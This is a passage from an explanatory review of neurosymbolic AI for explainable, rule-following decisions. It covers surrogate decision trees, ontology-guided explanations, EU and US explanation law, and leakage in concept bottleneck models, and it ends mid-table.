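# Neurosymbolic AI for explainable, rule-following decisions: what has been shown and where it fails

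## What neurosymbolic systems are and what is claimed for them

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence combines two older kinds of program. A neural network learns from examples and stores the result as numbers. A symbolic program works with explicit statements, such as rules and definitions, that a person can read. Researchers combine the two mainly for decisions that someone must be able to account for, such as a diagnosis, a refused loan or an emergency stop by a car. They hope that the network will handle messy input while the symbolic program supplies reasons for the decisions and limits on them.

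An invented example shows the parts of a neurosymbolic system. Ana applies to a bank for a mortgage. She earns 3,000 euros a month and already pays 1,500 of it towards other debts.

A neural network would take her application as a list of numbers, multiply each by a weight, add up the results and pass the sums through a simple non-linear function. It would repeat this through many layers to produce one number, say a 0.8 probability that she will default. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights. It starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them over thousands of past loans to bring the predictions closer to what happened. Such a network can pick up patterns that no loan officer has noticed, and it can work from scanned payslips as well as from figures. But the reason for Ana's 0.8 is spread across all the weights, and large networks have millions or even trillions of them.

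A rule is much simpler, for example "IF debt payments exceed 40 percent of income THEN refuse." Ana's payments come to 50 percent, so she is refused, and a clerk can tell her which rule applied and what would have to change. An ontology is a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. The bank's ontology might state that a mortgage is a kind of loan, so that a program can apply any rule about loans to Ana's mortgage without a separate rule for mortgages. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as "Ana works for City Hospital" and "City Hospital is a public employer." Following those two links shows that Ana has a public employer, which can serve as a reason for a decision. Ontologies and knowledge graphs are usually used together. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes the ontology as the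 set of types and constraints that governs the graph.

Programs consisting entirely of rules came first. MYCIN, a medical program from the early era of these "expert systems" in the 1970s and 1980s, could list the rules behind a diagnosis without a separate explaining device, because the rules were the program. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano of symbolic methods for explaining networks, notes this strength but also that such systems lost ground because they were brittle and their rules failed to cover unusual cases. Ana's bank would have the same trouble with a musician who earns nothing for ten months and a great deal in the other two, because it would be unclear which income to use in the forty percent rule.

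*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) gives three reasons why it is hard to write rules by hand. Nobody can write down everything relevant about a domain, few statements hold without exception, and much of the evidence arrives as images or sound. A black-and-white picture only 16 pixels square can take 2^256 different forms, so writing rules about pixels by hand is infeasible. Neural networks handle such input well, which is the practical case for combining them with symbolic methods.

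### Three designs

Stan and colleagues sort 273 studies, published between January 2017 and June 2025, by the point at which symbols come in.

In 79 of them, researchers extract symbols from a trained network. They leave the network *f* unchanged and look for a readable surrogate *s*, a rule set or decision tree whose outputs approximate those of *f*. Ana's bank could run thousands of applications through its network, record the decisions and fit a small tree to them. The network would still make the decisions, and the bank would use the tree to explain them. The usual difficulty is size, because a small rule set misses edge cases and a large one becomes unreadable.

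Another 71 studies inject knowledge during training. The training procedure then minimizes

L(θ) + λ·L_sym(θ; C)

where θ stands for the network's weights, L for its error on past cases, C for the rules, and L_sym for the extent to which its outputs violate them. The bank could add a penalty each time the network approves someone whose debts exceed the limit. The number λ sets the price of a violation. A high price buys more obedience, at some cost in accuracy if the rules are incomplete or wrong. It remains a price, though, and the trained network may still break the rule for a new applicant. Only a hard constraint, which makes the forbidden output impossible, guarantees otherwise. Injection also leaves open how the network reaches its answers: Stan and colleagues list among its limits that it certifies compliance without revealing the internal mechanism.

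The remaining 123 studies build hybrids, which reason with symbols when making a decision. In outline, the decision is R(g(x)), where a network *g* turns the raw input *x* into symbols and a reasoning procedure *R* works on those symbols. For Ana, *g* would take her bank statements and output "income irregular" and "debt high", and *R* would apply the bank's rules to them. The system outputs the list of rules that fired along with the verdict, much as MYCIN did. Other hybrids compile the rules into the network's layers, or let a network call a solver, a program that works out what follows from logical statements.

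Research has shifted towards designs that build symbols in. Studies of hybrids rose from 46 in 2020–2022 to 69 between 2023 and mid-2025, and studies of injection rose from 18 to 42, while those of extraction fell slightly, from 37 to 35. These counts come from leading AI journals and conferences, so they reflect what researchers publish rather than what banks or hospitals use. Stan and colleagues also found few studies with human subjects. This is a serious gap in research on explanation, because most of these papers give no evidence that reading an explanation helped anyone make better decisions.

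Researchers disagree about whether all three designs count as neurosymbolic. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (covering work up to mid-2026), Mättas, Järv and Tammet include a system only if symbols with a defined meaning take part in training or in reaching the answer. A decision tree fitted to an already trained network would probably not qualify, nor would a chatbot that only looks up documents. Belle and Marcus, by contrast, accept a "broad church" of systems. A buyer can therefore learn little from the label alone, and evidence that a hybrid's trace is accurate does not show that a surrogate is accurate.

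### Four claims

Advocates claim that neurosymbolic decisions are traceable, comply with stated knowledge, and are more accurate, and that people rely on them more appropriately. Each claim needs a different kind of test, and some advocates make these claims more strongly than others.

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, hold that a person can trace how a prediction came from particular symbols and correct a symbol that is wrong. This requires that the reasoning stay within bounds and that each symbol represent the same thing in the network as it does to the people who wrote the rules. *Neurosymbolic AI* (2023) is more sweeping, expressing the belief that knowledge graphs encoding policy and regulations can provide explainability, accountability, rigorous auditing and safety. US credit rules require lenders to give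 specific reasons for a refusal even when a complex algorithm is behind it, and Stan and colleagues argue that extracted rules translate readily into the standard reason codes.

Neurosymbolic systems are said to improve compliance because a symbolic component can exclude outcomes that break a rule. A neural network alone outputs probabilities, as Belle and Marcus point out, and may assign a high one to such an outcome. Chiatti and colleagues describe a range of assurances, from networks trained with no requirements to layers that assign zero probability to any forbidden output. Marra and colleagues distinguish encouraging compliance, which is all that a penalty in training does, from enforcing it when the system runs. Even enforcement covers only the stated property under stated assumptions, as Mättas and colleagues stress, so a bank that enforces its debt limit has guaranteed nothing about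 fairness.

Advocates disagree about whether neurosymbolic systems are more accurate than ordinary neural networks. Those who expect an improvement argue that a network need not learn from data what people have already told it, so it should need fewer examples and generalize better. Chiatti and colleagues write of substantial gains in data efficiency over purely neural baselines. Marra and colleagues call the benefit a research hypothesis and warn that wrong or overly strict constraints can make results worse. Stan and colleagues report that hybrids often close the accuracy gap with ordinary networks on synthetic tests, but that on real-world data some still lose a few points of accuracy in exchange for being inspectable.

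The claim about people is the least precise. Stan and colleagues write that users who get an explanation are more likely to trust and adopt a system, and Belle and Marcus call the approach the most promising path for applications that need trustworthiness. But a loan officer who accepts every recommendation trusts the system completely and catches none of its mistakes. A bank needs the officer to follow good advice and reject bad advice, which is called appropriate reliance. More trust can make this harder, and Stan and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which people shown a transparent model were worse at correcting its large mistakes.

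### The case against

Some argue that networks need no such structure because more data and computing power alone will bring reliable reasoning. Belle and Marcus call this the "scaling is all you need" hypothesis and reject it. Their evidence is mostly studies from 2022 to 2025 in which language models failed at planning, at puzzles that require exact procedures and at business tasks spread over several turns of conversation. Models have improved a great deal since, so those failures no longer show what a network cannot do. The success of newer systems doesn't show that scaling is enough either, because many of them are partly symbolic. Marra and colleagues note that developers of frontier models already use solvers and proof checkers, both as tools and as a source of training signals. Belle and Marcus count such combinations as neurosymbolic. A defender of scaling can reply that a general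 network that calls a solver when needed is very different from a system whose designers wrote the domain's rules into it.

The scaling argument is much stronger against the claim about accuracy than against the claims about traceability and compliance. A lender that must give reasons for its decisions needs them however accurate its predictions are, and a network that has followed the debt limit in a million cases is still not guaranteed to follow it in the next one.

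Others object because they want more transparency. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Stan and colleagues cite her among those who consider the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. If she is right about Ana's case, the bank should drop the network. Ana's income and debts are already recorded as numbers, so a short list of rules could decide her case directly from them, and those rules would also be the explanation.

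This argument is strong when the input is a table, and anyone offering a hybrid for such a task ought to show that a plain rule list does worse. The argument is weaker when the input is a scan, a photograph or free text. Programs that learn rules from structured data do not learn to recognize things in raw images, so a neural network currently has to turn the pixels into statements first. Plain models also have a limit, since a decision tree ten levels deep is transparent in principle but still overwhelms most readers.

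### Fidelity, faithfulness and compliance

Much of the dispute concerns three properties that are easy to confuse. Fidelity is the share of cases in which a surrogate model gives the same output as the network it imitates. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the decision. Compliance means that the system's output follows the stated rules, regardless of how the output was produced.

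Suppose the bank's network has learned to refuse people from certain districts, and most heavily indebted applicants happen to live there. The bank fits a tree to the network's decisions using only income and debts. The resulting tree is the 40 percent rule, and it matches the network in 95 of 100 cases, so its fidelity is 95 percent. But the rule is an unfaithful explanation of Ana's refusal, because the network refused her for where she lives. It would still refuse her if she paid off her debts, but not if she moved out of those districts.

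Now suppose the bank adds a filter that turns every approval above the debt limit into a refusal. Of 100 applicants, the system refuses all 20 who are over the limit and 30 others for reasons hidden in the network. The policy does not forbid extra refusals, so the system complies with it fully. But if the bank sends all 50 people a letter citing the debt limit, 30 of the letters are untrue. The debt rule, used as a surrogate for the system, agrees with it in only 70 of the 100 cases.

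An explanation can also be faithful when the decision breaks the rule. The network might approve Ana despite the limit because she has been a customer for twenty years. An accurate explanation would report that reason, which is what an auditor would want to see.

Some policies restrict what information a system may use rather than what it may output, so checking its outputs is not enough. Stan and colleagues give the example of a bank that forbids the use of ZIP codes, to avoid discrimination by neighbourhood. Even if the bank deletes ZIP codes from the data, a model can reconstruct them from property values or the types of local business.

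Hybrids give more faithful explanations, but only for part of the decision. If the rule "income irregular AND debt high, THEN refuse" fired, the trace accurately records that it fired. It does not show why the network labelled Ana's income irregular. The label may reflect gaps between her salary payments, or it may reflect her employer's name or the layout of her bank's statements. Marra and colleagues state that such explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not explain how the neural component produced its symbols. To find that out, researchers have to study the network itself, for instance by tracing its circuits.

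This matters less when something else checks the symbols. In AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematical system, a network proposes steps and a proof checker called Lean verifies them. Chiatti and colleagues observe that AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposes a particular lemma. A mathematician can accept this because the proof is valid wherever the lemma came from. But "income irregular" is a statement about Ana's life, which no proof checker can confirm. If that label is wrong, applying the rules correctly will still produce a wrong refusal. Even when a network's answers are correct and follow the rules, its symbols may mean something other than their names, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut.

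## Loans and heart disease: explaining a network with a decision tree and an ontology

How well a surrogate model explains a bank's network depends on how closely the surrogate matches the network. Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* in the mid-1990s, builds decision trees as surrogates. In *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (2021), Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues added an ontology to Trepan and tested on volunteers whether this made the trees easier to understand. They trained one network on loan applications and another on the records of heart patients.

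### How Trepan grows a tree

A decision tree is a chart of questions. Each answer leads down a branch to another question or to an end point, called a leaf, which gives the outcome. Most programs that learn trees use past cases and their actual outcomes, but Trepan replaces those outcomes with the network's outputs because it is meant to imitate the network, including its mistakes. If the network would refuse an applicant who repaid her loan, Trepan records a refusal.

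All the cases begin in one group, and Trepan looks for the question that best separates the refusals from the approvals. The version that Confalonieri and colleagues describe scores each question by its information gain:

IG(X, S) = H(S) − Σⱼ (|Sⱼ| / |S|) · H(Sⱼ)

Here S is the group of cases, X is the feature the question concerns, and Sⱼ is the subgroup with answer j. H is entropy, which measures how mixed the outcomes in a group are. With two outcomes, it ranges from 0, when every case has the same outcome, to 1, when the cases are split evenly.

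Suppose the network refuses 100 of 200 applicants, so the entropy is 1. A question about length of employment divides them into two groups of 100, one with 90 refusals and the other with 10. The entropy falls to 0.47, a gain of 0.53. A question about owning property divides them into groups with 75 and 25 refusals, a gain of only 0.19. Trepan therefore selects the employment question. It can also combine conditions in a single question, such as whether an applicant meets at least two of three.

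Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of cases because each question divides the group again. Trepan can generate more and use the network to classify them. For a branch that only self-employed applicants with high debts reach, it keeps those two facts fixed, draws random values for everything else and runs the invented applicants through the network. Craven and Shavlik had it use at least 1,000 cases, real or invented, to choose each question. However, Trepan draws each value separately, according to how common it is in the training data, so it may combine an age of 20 with thirty years in the same job. Parts of the tree may then describe how the network treats impossible applicants.

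Trepan extends the tree first where this promises to raise fidelity most. It gives each unfinished node *n* the score

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already matches the network. A node that receives 20 percent of cases and matches on 70 percent of them scores 0.06. A node that receives 5 percent and matches on half scores 0.025, so it has to wait. A node becomes a leaf once the network gives nearly all its cases the same outcome. Growth also stops at a preset size, which was 15 questions in the original experiments. This limit keeps the tree readable, but it also means that the tree may leave out some of what the network does.

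Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four datasets. Fidelity ranged from 85.7 percent, for recognizing a type of DNA sequence, to 95.9 percent, for predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes, and was 94.1 percent on heart disease. The extracted trees also predicted more accurately than trees learned directly from the data. On heart disease, their accuracy was 81.8 percent, compared with 71.0 percent for the directly learned trees and 84.5 percent for the network. Craven and Shavlik counted the questions and symbols in each tree as a proxy for readability, but did not test the trees with readers.

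### Adding the ontology

Confalonieri and colleagues suspected that people find questions about general concepts easier than questions about specific ones. They wrote a small ontology for each domain, with 28 classes for loans and 29 for heart disease, and used it to measure how specific each feature is. They call this measure information content:

IC(X) = 1 − log(concepts under X) / log(concepts in the ontology)

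In their worked example, the ontology yields 13 concepts. Twelve of them fall under "entity", which gives it an information content of about 0.03 (the paper prints 0.04). Only two fall under "loan applicant", counting the concept itself and an empty one, for an information content of 0.73. Their program, Trepan Reloaded, then marks down the score of every question accordingly:

IG′(X, S) = (1 − IC(X)) · IG(X, S)

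This can change which question the tree uses. If length of employment is as specific as "loan applicant", its gain falls from 0.53 to 0.14, while the gain for owning property falls only from 0.19 to 0.18 if that feature is as general as "entity". Trepan Reloaded would then use the property question, although it separates refusals from approvals much less well. A feature missing from the ontology scores zero, so it can never appear in the tree.

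In one of the published loan trees, gender comes first because the ontology treats it as more abstract than being married or self-employed. Credit history and education do not appear because the ontology has no concepts for them. Since the order of the questions depends on the ontology as well as the network, readers can't safely conclude that the lender considers gender before anything else. Nor can they conclude that the lender ignores credit history, which would be missing however heavily the network weighed it. Whoever writes the ontology partly decides which reasons an explanation can contain. This could mislead an auditor looking for sex discrimination in either direction, since a different ontology might have moved gender down the tree or left it out.

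An ontology can also help build a surrogate tree without choosing the tree's questions. Confalonieri and colleagues describe Doctor XAI, a program that explains a network's prediction of a patient's next visit. It uses a medical ontology to find patients with related diagnoses, varies their records to create artificial neighbours, and fits a small decision tree to the network's behaviour around that one prediction. Its developers found that the ontology could raise the tree's fidelity to the network, but they did not test the explanations on people.

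### What the volunteers understood

For the user study, Confalonieri and colleagues extracted twelve trees: small, medium and large ones for each domain, with and without the ontology. Sixty-three volunteers answered questions about the trees online, 34 about loans and 29 about heart disease. None knew which trees used the ontology.

The volunteers had four tasks. They classified a case by following the tree. They inspected the tree to judge, for example, whether a man's education affects his eligibility for a loan. They compared pairs of trees of the same size and rated which was easier to understand. Finally, they looked for an action that would change an outcome, such as what a man with three children could do after being refused a loan.

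| Task | Correct without ontology | Correct with ontology | Mean time without | Mean time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43.3 s | 24.3 s |
| Inspect the tree | 78% | 90% | 28.4 s | 21.3 s |
| Find an action | 49% | 67% | 117.5 s | 57.8 s |

Volunteers were also more confident when using the ontology trees. In the direct comparison, they preferred these trees at small and medium sizes, but at large sizes the preference was clear only for loans.

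The improvement is large. The ontology trees were slightly simpler, but the difference in correct answers remained when the researchers took complexity into account. However, the study used only six pairs of trees, and the statistical analysis allowed for differences between volunteers but not for the chance that one or two trees happened to be unusually clear. Leaving out awkward features might also have helped as much as preferring general ones, and the study did not separate the two effects.

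The volunteers were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. Twenty-eight of the 63 had a PhD, and 47 were already somewhat familiar with decision trees. Most loan applicants would probably do worse with either kind of tree. Finding an action is the task closest to what a refused applicant needs, and a third of the answers were wrong even with the ontology. The gain in correct answers on that task was statistically clear only for loans.

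The study counted an answer as correct if it agreed with the tree. If the tree implied that a higher income would get the man his loan, "earn more" was correct even if the network would not have changed its output. The volunteers did not have to predict the network's output, notice its errors or decide a real case. The study therefore measured how well people understood the trees, not the networks. Whether explanations improve professionals' decisions is a separate question, which researchers have studied with doctors diagnosing melanoma.

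### When the tree and the network disagree

Using the ontology lowered fidelity only slightly, from 92.75 to 92.64 percent for loans and from 89.25 to 88.17 percent for heart disease. Most of the mismatch comes from replacing a network with a small tree.

A rough calculation suggests that the ontology's benefit outweighed this drawback. Suppose a person uses a loan tree to predict the network's decision, and their mistakes in reading the tree are independent of the tree's own mistakes. With two possible outcomes, the prediction is right if both the reading and the tree are right, or if both are wrong. Based on the scores for classifying a case, about 82 percent of predictions would be correct with the plain trees and 88 percent with the ontology trees. Nobody measured the accuracy of these predictions directly, and the reading scores combine both domains.

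Still, a fidelity of 92.64 percent means that the tree and the network give different outcomes in about 74 of every 1,000 loan cases. Some of these are approvals, which few people ask to have explained. But if the bank refuses 300 of the 1,000 applicants and half the disagreements are among them, the tree would give reasons for approval to 37 people the network refused, about one in eight of all those refused. For the other refused applicants, the tree and the network agree on the outcome but may have reached it for different reasons, as with the bank whose network refused people because of their district.

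On loans, the network was right in 85.98 percent of test cases and the ontology tree in 80.87 percent. On heart disease, the figures were 94.65 and 82.80 percent. When two models disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of them is right. So if all the figures come from the same test cases, the network was right in about 62 of the 74 loan disagreements and the tree in about 12.

The heart disease result is more lopsided. The tree and the network disagree on about 118 patients in 1,000, and the network correctly classifies about 118 more patients in 1,000 than the tree does. In nearly every disagreement, then, the network was right and the tree was wrong, so a cardiologist who studied the tree would learn least about the patients for whom the network is most useful.

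The heart disease figures should be read with caution. The dataset holds 303 patients, so one percentage point is at most three people. Craven and Shavlik trained a similar network on the same dataset and reported 84.5 percent accuracy, averaged over ten test sets. A ten-point difference between such similar networks suggests that accuracy depends heavily on which patients are in the test set.

These numbers also bear on Rudin's argument for using interpretable models from the start. If the bank let the ontology tree make the decisions, it would make about 51 more mistakes per 1,000 applications than if it used the network, but every refusal would follow from questions the applicant could read. Confalonieri and colleagues argue that extracting a tree from a network is still better than learning one directly, because their directly learned trees were about twice as complex. The two kinds of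 tree were nearly equal in accuracy, and the directly learned loan tree reached 80.48 percent. A lender could reasonably give up the network's modest advantage over a readable model, but the reported gap of twelve points for heart disease would be much harder to accept.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender cannot avoid the rule simply by buying its scores from another company. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that, under an earlier judgment, SCHUFA, the score itself counts as an automated decision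 if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The main ruling on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It also gave her a score that contradicted the refusal, since according to the Austrian court handling the case it showed very good credit standing.

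The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Austrian court could, however, find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the score it gave her and the one behind the refusal. It also could not withhold everything as a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

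This duty applies now. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but the European Parliament was still considering them in August (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*).

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. A person can ask the organization using a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among the high-risk uses.

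It is less clear whether lenders already owe such explanations. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed the main rules for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which therefore applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026, as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But the right in Article 86 concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed. The amended Act will cover systems already in service before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. A lender using such a system in December 2026 therefore probably owes nothing yet under Article 86, though the text does not fully settle the matter.

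In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Stan and colleagues favour using extracted rules for this purpose, but they list "surrogate drift" among the pitfalls. If a bank updated its network but kept the old tree, it would give applicants reasons based on a model it no longer used.

### Would a surrogate's reasons be good enough?

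A small tree does well on one half of the European test because it is concise, most people can follow it, and it shows which changes would lead to a different outcome. The Court of Justice of the European Union also accepted that an explanation need not disclose the full algorithm, so a lender could argue that a surrogate is the plain summary the law requires.

A tree fitted after the fact may not meet the words "actually applied", because the bank did not apply it to anyone, although the judgment does not discuss surrogates. In the 74 cases where the tree and the network give different outcomes, the bank would repeat Dun & Bradstreet's mistake if it sent the tree's account without explaining the difference. Even where the outcomes match, the letter may give the wrong reason. The same problem arises in the United States, since a reason can be specific and still have played no part in the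 refusal.

A bank can check much of this before it writes to anyone. Suppose the tree refuses Ana because her debts take more than 40 percent of her income. The bank first confirms that the network refused her too. It then reruns her application through the network with her monthly debt payments lowered from 1,500 euros to 1,100, about 37 percent of her income. If the network now approves her, the bank can truthfully tell her that lower debts would have changed the result. If the network still refuses her, because of her district for instance, the tree's reason was not enough to explain the refusal.

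In this procedure the tree only suggests which change to try, and the evidence comes from the network. The check takes just one more run of a model that the bank already operates, but it can miss something important. The network may reject Ana's application only because she combines high debts with an address in one of those districts, in which case changing either one would get her the loan. If the bank tests only her debts, its letter to her will be true, but it will never discover that her address also counted against her.

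## Knee X-rays and bird photographs: deciding through named concepts

A bank that explains its network with a decision tree has to check the tree's reasons, because the network did not use them to decide. Researchers designed the concept bottleneck model to avoid this problem. One network predicts a set of named properties, called concepts, from the input, and a second model makes the decision from those concepts alone. The design suits images, which a plain list of rules cannot handle directly.

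*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea and tested it on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis from 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten features that radiologists had already assessed, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was identifying 200 species from 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

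### Two models in a row

The prediction is

ŷ = f(g(x))

where *x* is the image, *g* is the network that predicts the concepts, and *f* is the model that decides from them. Since *f* never receives the image, everything it uses has to pass through the concept scores. A radiologist can read those scores. If *g* has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can overwrite that score and run *f* again.

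Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the pair. In independent training, *g* learns to predict concepts from images, while *f* learns to decide from the true concepts that people recorded. The drawback is that *f* meets *g*'s imperfect predictions only once the system is in use. In sequential training, *g* learns first and *f* then learns from its predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimize

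decision error + λ · concept error

where λ sets the price of getting a concept wrong. If the price is low, the concept scores can drift away from their labels whenever that improves the decision.

For birds, *f* added up weighted concept scores. For knees, it was a small three-layer network, so a radiologist could read the ten features but would have to change them and watch the result to learn how *f* combined them.

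### Accuracy and corrections

| Training | Knee error (grade points) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The knee error is the root mean square error, a measure of the typical mistake that gives large mistakes more weight, on a scale from 0 to 3. The bottleneck did not increase the error on knees. With sequential training, the bottleneck model needed only a quarter of the X-rays to match the ordinary network, although each X-ray needed ten extra labels. On birds, the bottleneck added between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points of error.

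The bottleneck models did better when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, pairing each species with one kind of background in training, and then reshuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 percent of the birds, compared with 48 to 50 percent for the bottleneck models. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so it appears against many backgrounds in training, which makes the background a poorer clue to the concept than to the species.

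Replacing two of the ten predicted knee concepts with their true values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A program made these corrections by looking up the recorded values, so no radiologist took part. The benefit also depended on how the model was trained. The independent model was the most accurate once all ten concepts were corrected, while a joint model with a very low λ became slightly worse.

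Those results are six years old, and later models have closed the gap on birds. In *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), six bottleneck models identified 70 to 74 percent of the birds, compared with 73 percent for an ordinary network of the same type. Both kinds of model scored lower than in 2020, but the two studies started from different networks, so only the gaps are comparable.

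Corrections have also become more effective. In the original design, correcting one concept left all the others unchanged, although a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat too. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, adds a set of typical appearances, each with its own probability for every concept. A correction then changes the weight of each appearance *k*:

new weight of k = π_k · L_k / Σ_l (π_l · L_l)

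Here π_k is the old weight and L_k is the probability of the user's answer under that appearance. For example, there might be two equally likely appearances, one mostly black and one mostly brown. The crown and the throat each have a 0.9 probability of being black in the first and 0.1 in the second. At first, the throat has a 50 percent chance of being black. Once the user confirms a black crown, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the chance of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent.

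With five corrections, the accuracy of Park's model on bird photographs rose from 72.4 to 96.9 percent. An earlier model that also links concepts reached 87.5 percent, and one that treats them separately reached 76.8. Park then simulated users who gave the wrong answer a fifth of the time. Accuracy averaged over the whole sequence of corrections fell from 99.3 to 82.3 percent if the model treated every answer as correct, but only to 93.7 percent if it allowed for mistakes. To allow for them, the model needed the error rate in advance, which a hospital would have to estimate.

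The way the birds were labeled inflates all these results. Koh and colleagues replaced each label with the majority label for the species, so if more than half the crows had black wings, every crow was labeled black-winged. Park did the same. A simulated correction therefore gives the species' typical trait, even when the photograph shows something different. A birdwatcher who could supply those answers reliably would often know the species already, so 96.9 percent is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for real users. Researchers have studied real users more directly in work with doctors diagnosing melanoma.

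### What a score of 0.73 can carry

Reading and correcting concepts is useful only if each score measures the concept it is named after. Most bottleneck models pass on a "soft" score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. A score of 0.73 for "bone spur" should mean a 73 percent chance that the knee has one.

In an invented example, 100 knees all have bone spurs, 50 with severe arthritis and 50 with mild. Someone who knows only about the spurs can only guess the severity, and will be right about half the time. Now suppose *g* gives a score of 0.73 to 40 of the severe knees and 10 of the mild ones, and 0.91 to the rest. Both scores indicate a bone spur, but *f* can learn to predict "severe" at 0.73 and "mild" at 0.91, and be right 80 times out of 100. The 30 additional correct predictions come from something else in the X-ray, perhaps the width of the joint space, that affects the exact score.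 Researchers call this concept leakage.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where *y* is the right answer, *c* is the plain yes-or-no concept, ĉ is the soft score, and H is entropy, the same measure of mixed outcomes that Trepan uses. In the example, knowing the score lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.72, so 0.28 bits leak.

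Leakage can cause an accurate correction to make the prediction worse. A radiologist who sees the bone spur might raise the score from 0.73 to 1. She is right about the spur, but 1 is closer to 0.91 than to 0.73, so the prediction may switch from severe to mild. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns of this effect.

Standard training does little to prevent leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses two terms from information theory to describe the problem. A representation of a concept is sufficient if it contains everything about that concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Rewarding *g* for accurate concepts encourages sufficiency but not minimality.

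### Experiments that exposed leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, returned to the knee X-rays and gave each model a single concept. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value produced an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models, which had only a predicted score for that concept, had much lower errors of 0.44 to 0.50. The joint model's error with all ten concepts was 0.42, so one score contained nearly as much information about the grade as ten. Independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to those from the true values.

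The same problem can occur without joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". They first trained *g* on these concepts, then trained *f* to tell odd digits from even ones. Because the concepts could not help with this task, *f* should have been right 50 percent of the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

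This happens because a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits. Some digits look more like a 4 than others do, so even very low scores show roughly where an image lies among all the images. That position gives some information about whether the digit is odd.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues had models predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but supplied concepts for the signs of only two. Those two signs agree half the time, which determines the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the third number, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. A model using only the true concepts therefore can't exceed 75 percent accuracy. The jointly trained models exceeded 90 percent, so their two concept scores must also have carried information about the third number.

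### Right concepts for the wrong reasons

A model can also predict a concept accurately without using the part of the image that the concept names. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a score. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. Such maps are themselves uncertain. Alshami and colleagues found that 22 to 68 percent of the map fell on the correct part of the bird, depending on the model and the mapping method. On Pascal-Part, a set of photographs with small labelled parts, every method gave less than 10 percent.

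A test with altered birds avoids this uncertainty. Alshami and colleagues gave the models synthetic images in which one attribute of a species had been replaced by another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34 percent of cases, which is below chance, although most had scored 95 or 96 percent for concept accuracy on ordinary photographs. They seem to have memorized a list of attributes for each species, which the majority-vote labels make easy by giving every bird of a species the same list. If so, an explanation that presents black wings as a reason for identifying a crow has the order backwards, since the network may have recognized the crow first and then inferred the wings.

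### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1, which gives "hard" concepts. In the knee example, 0.73 and 0.91 both become 1, and the hidden distinction disappears. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage from individual hard concepts, but the cost in accuracy varied enormously:

| Images | Hard concepts | Soft concepts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
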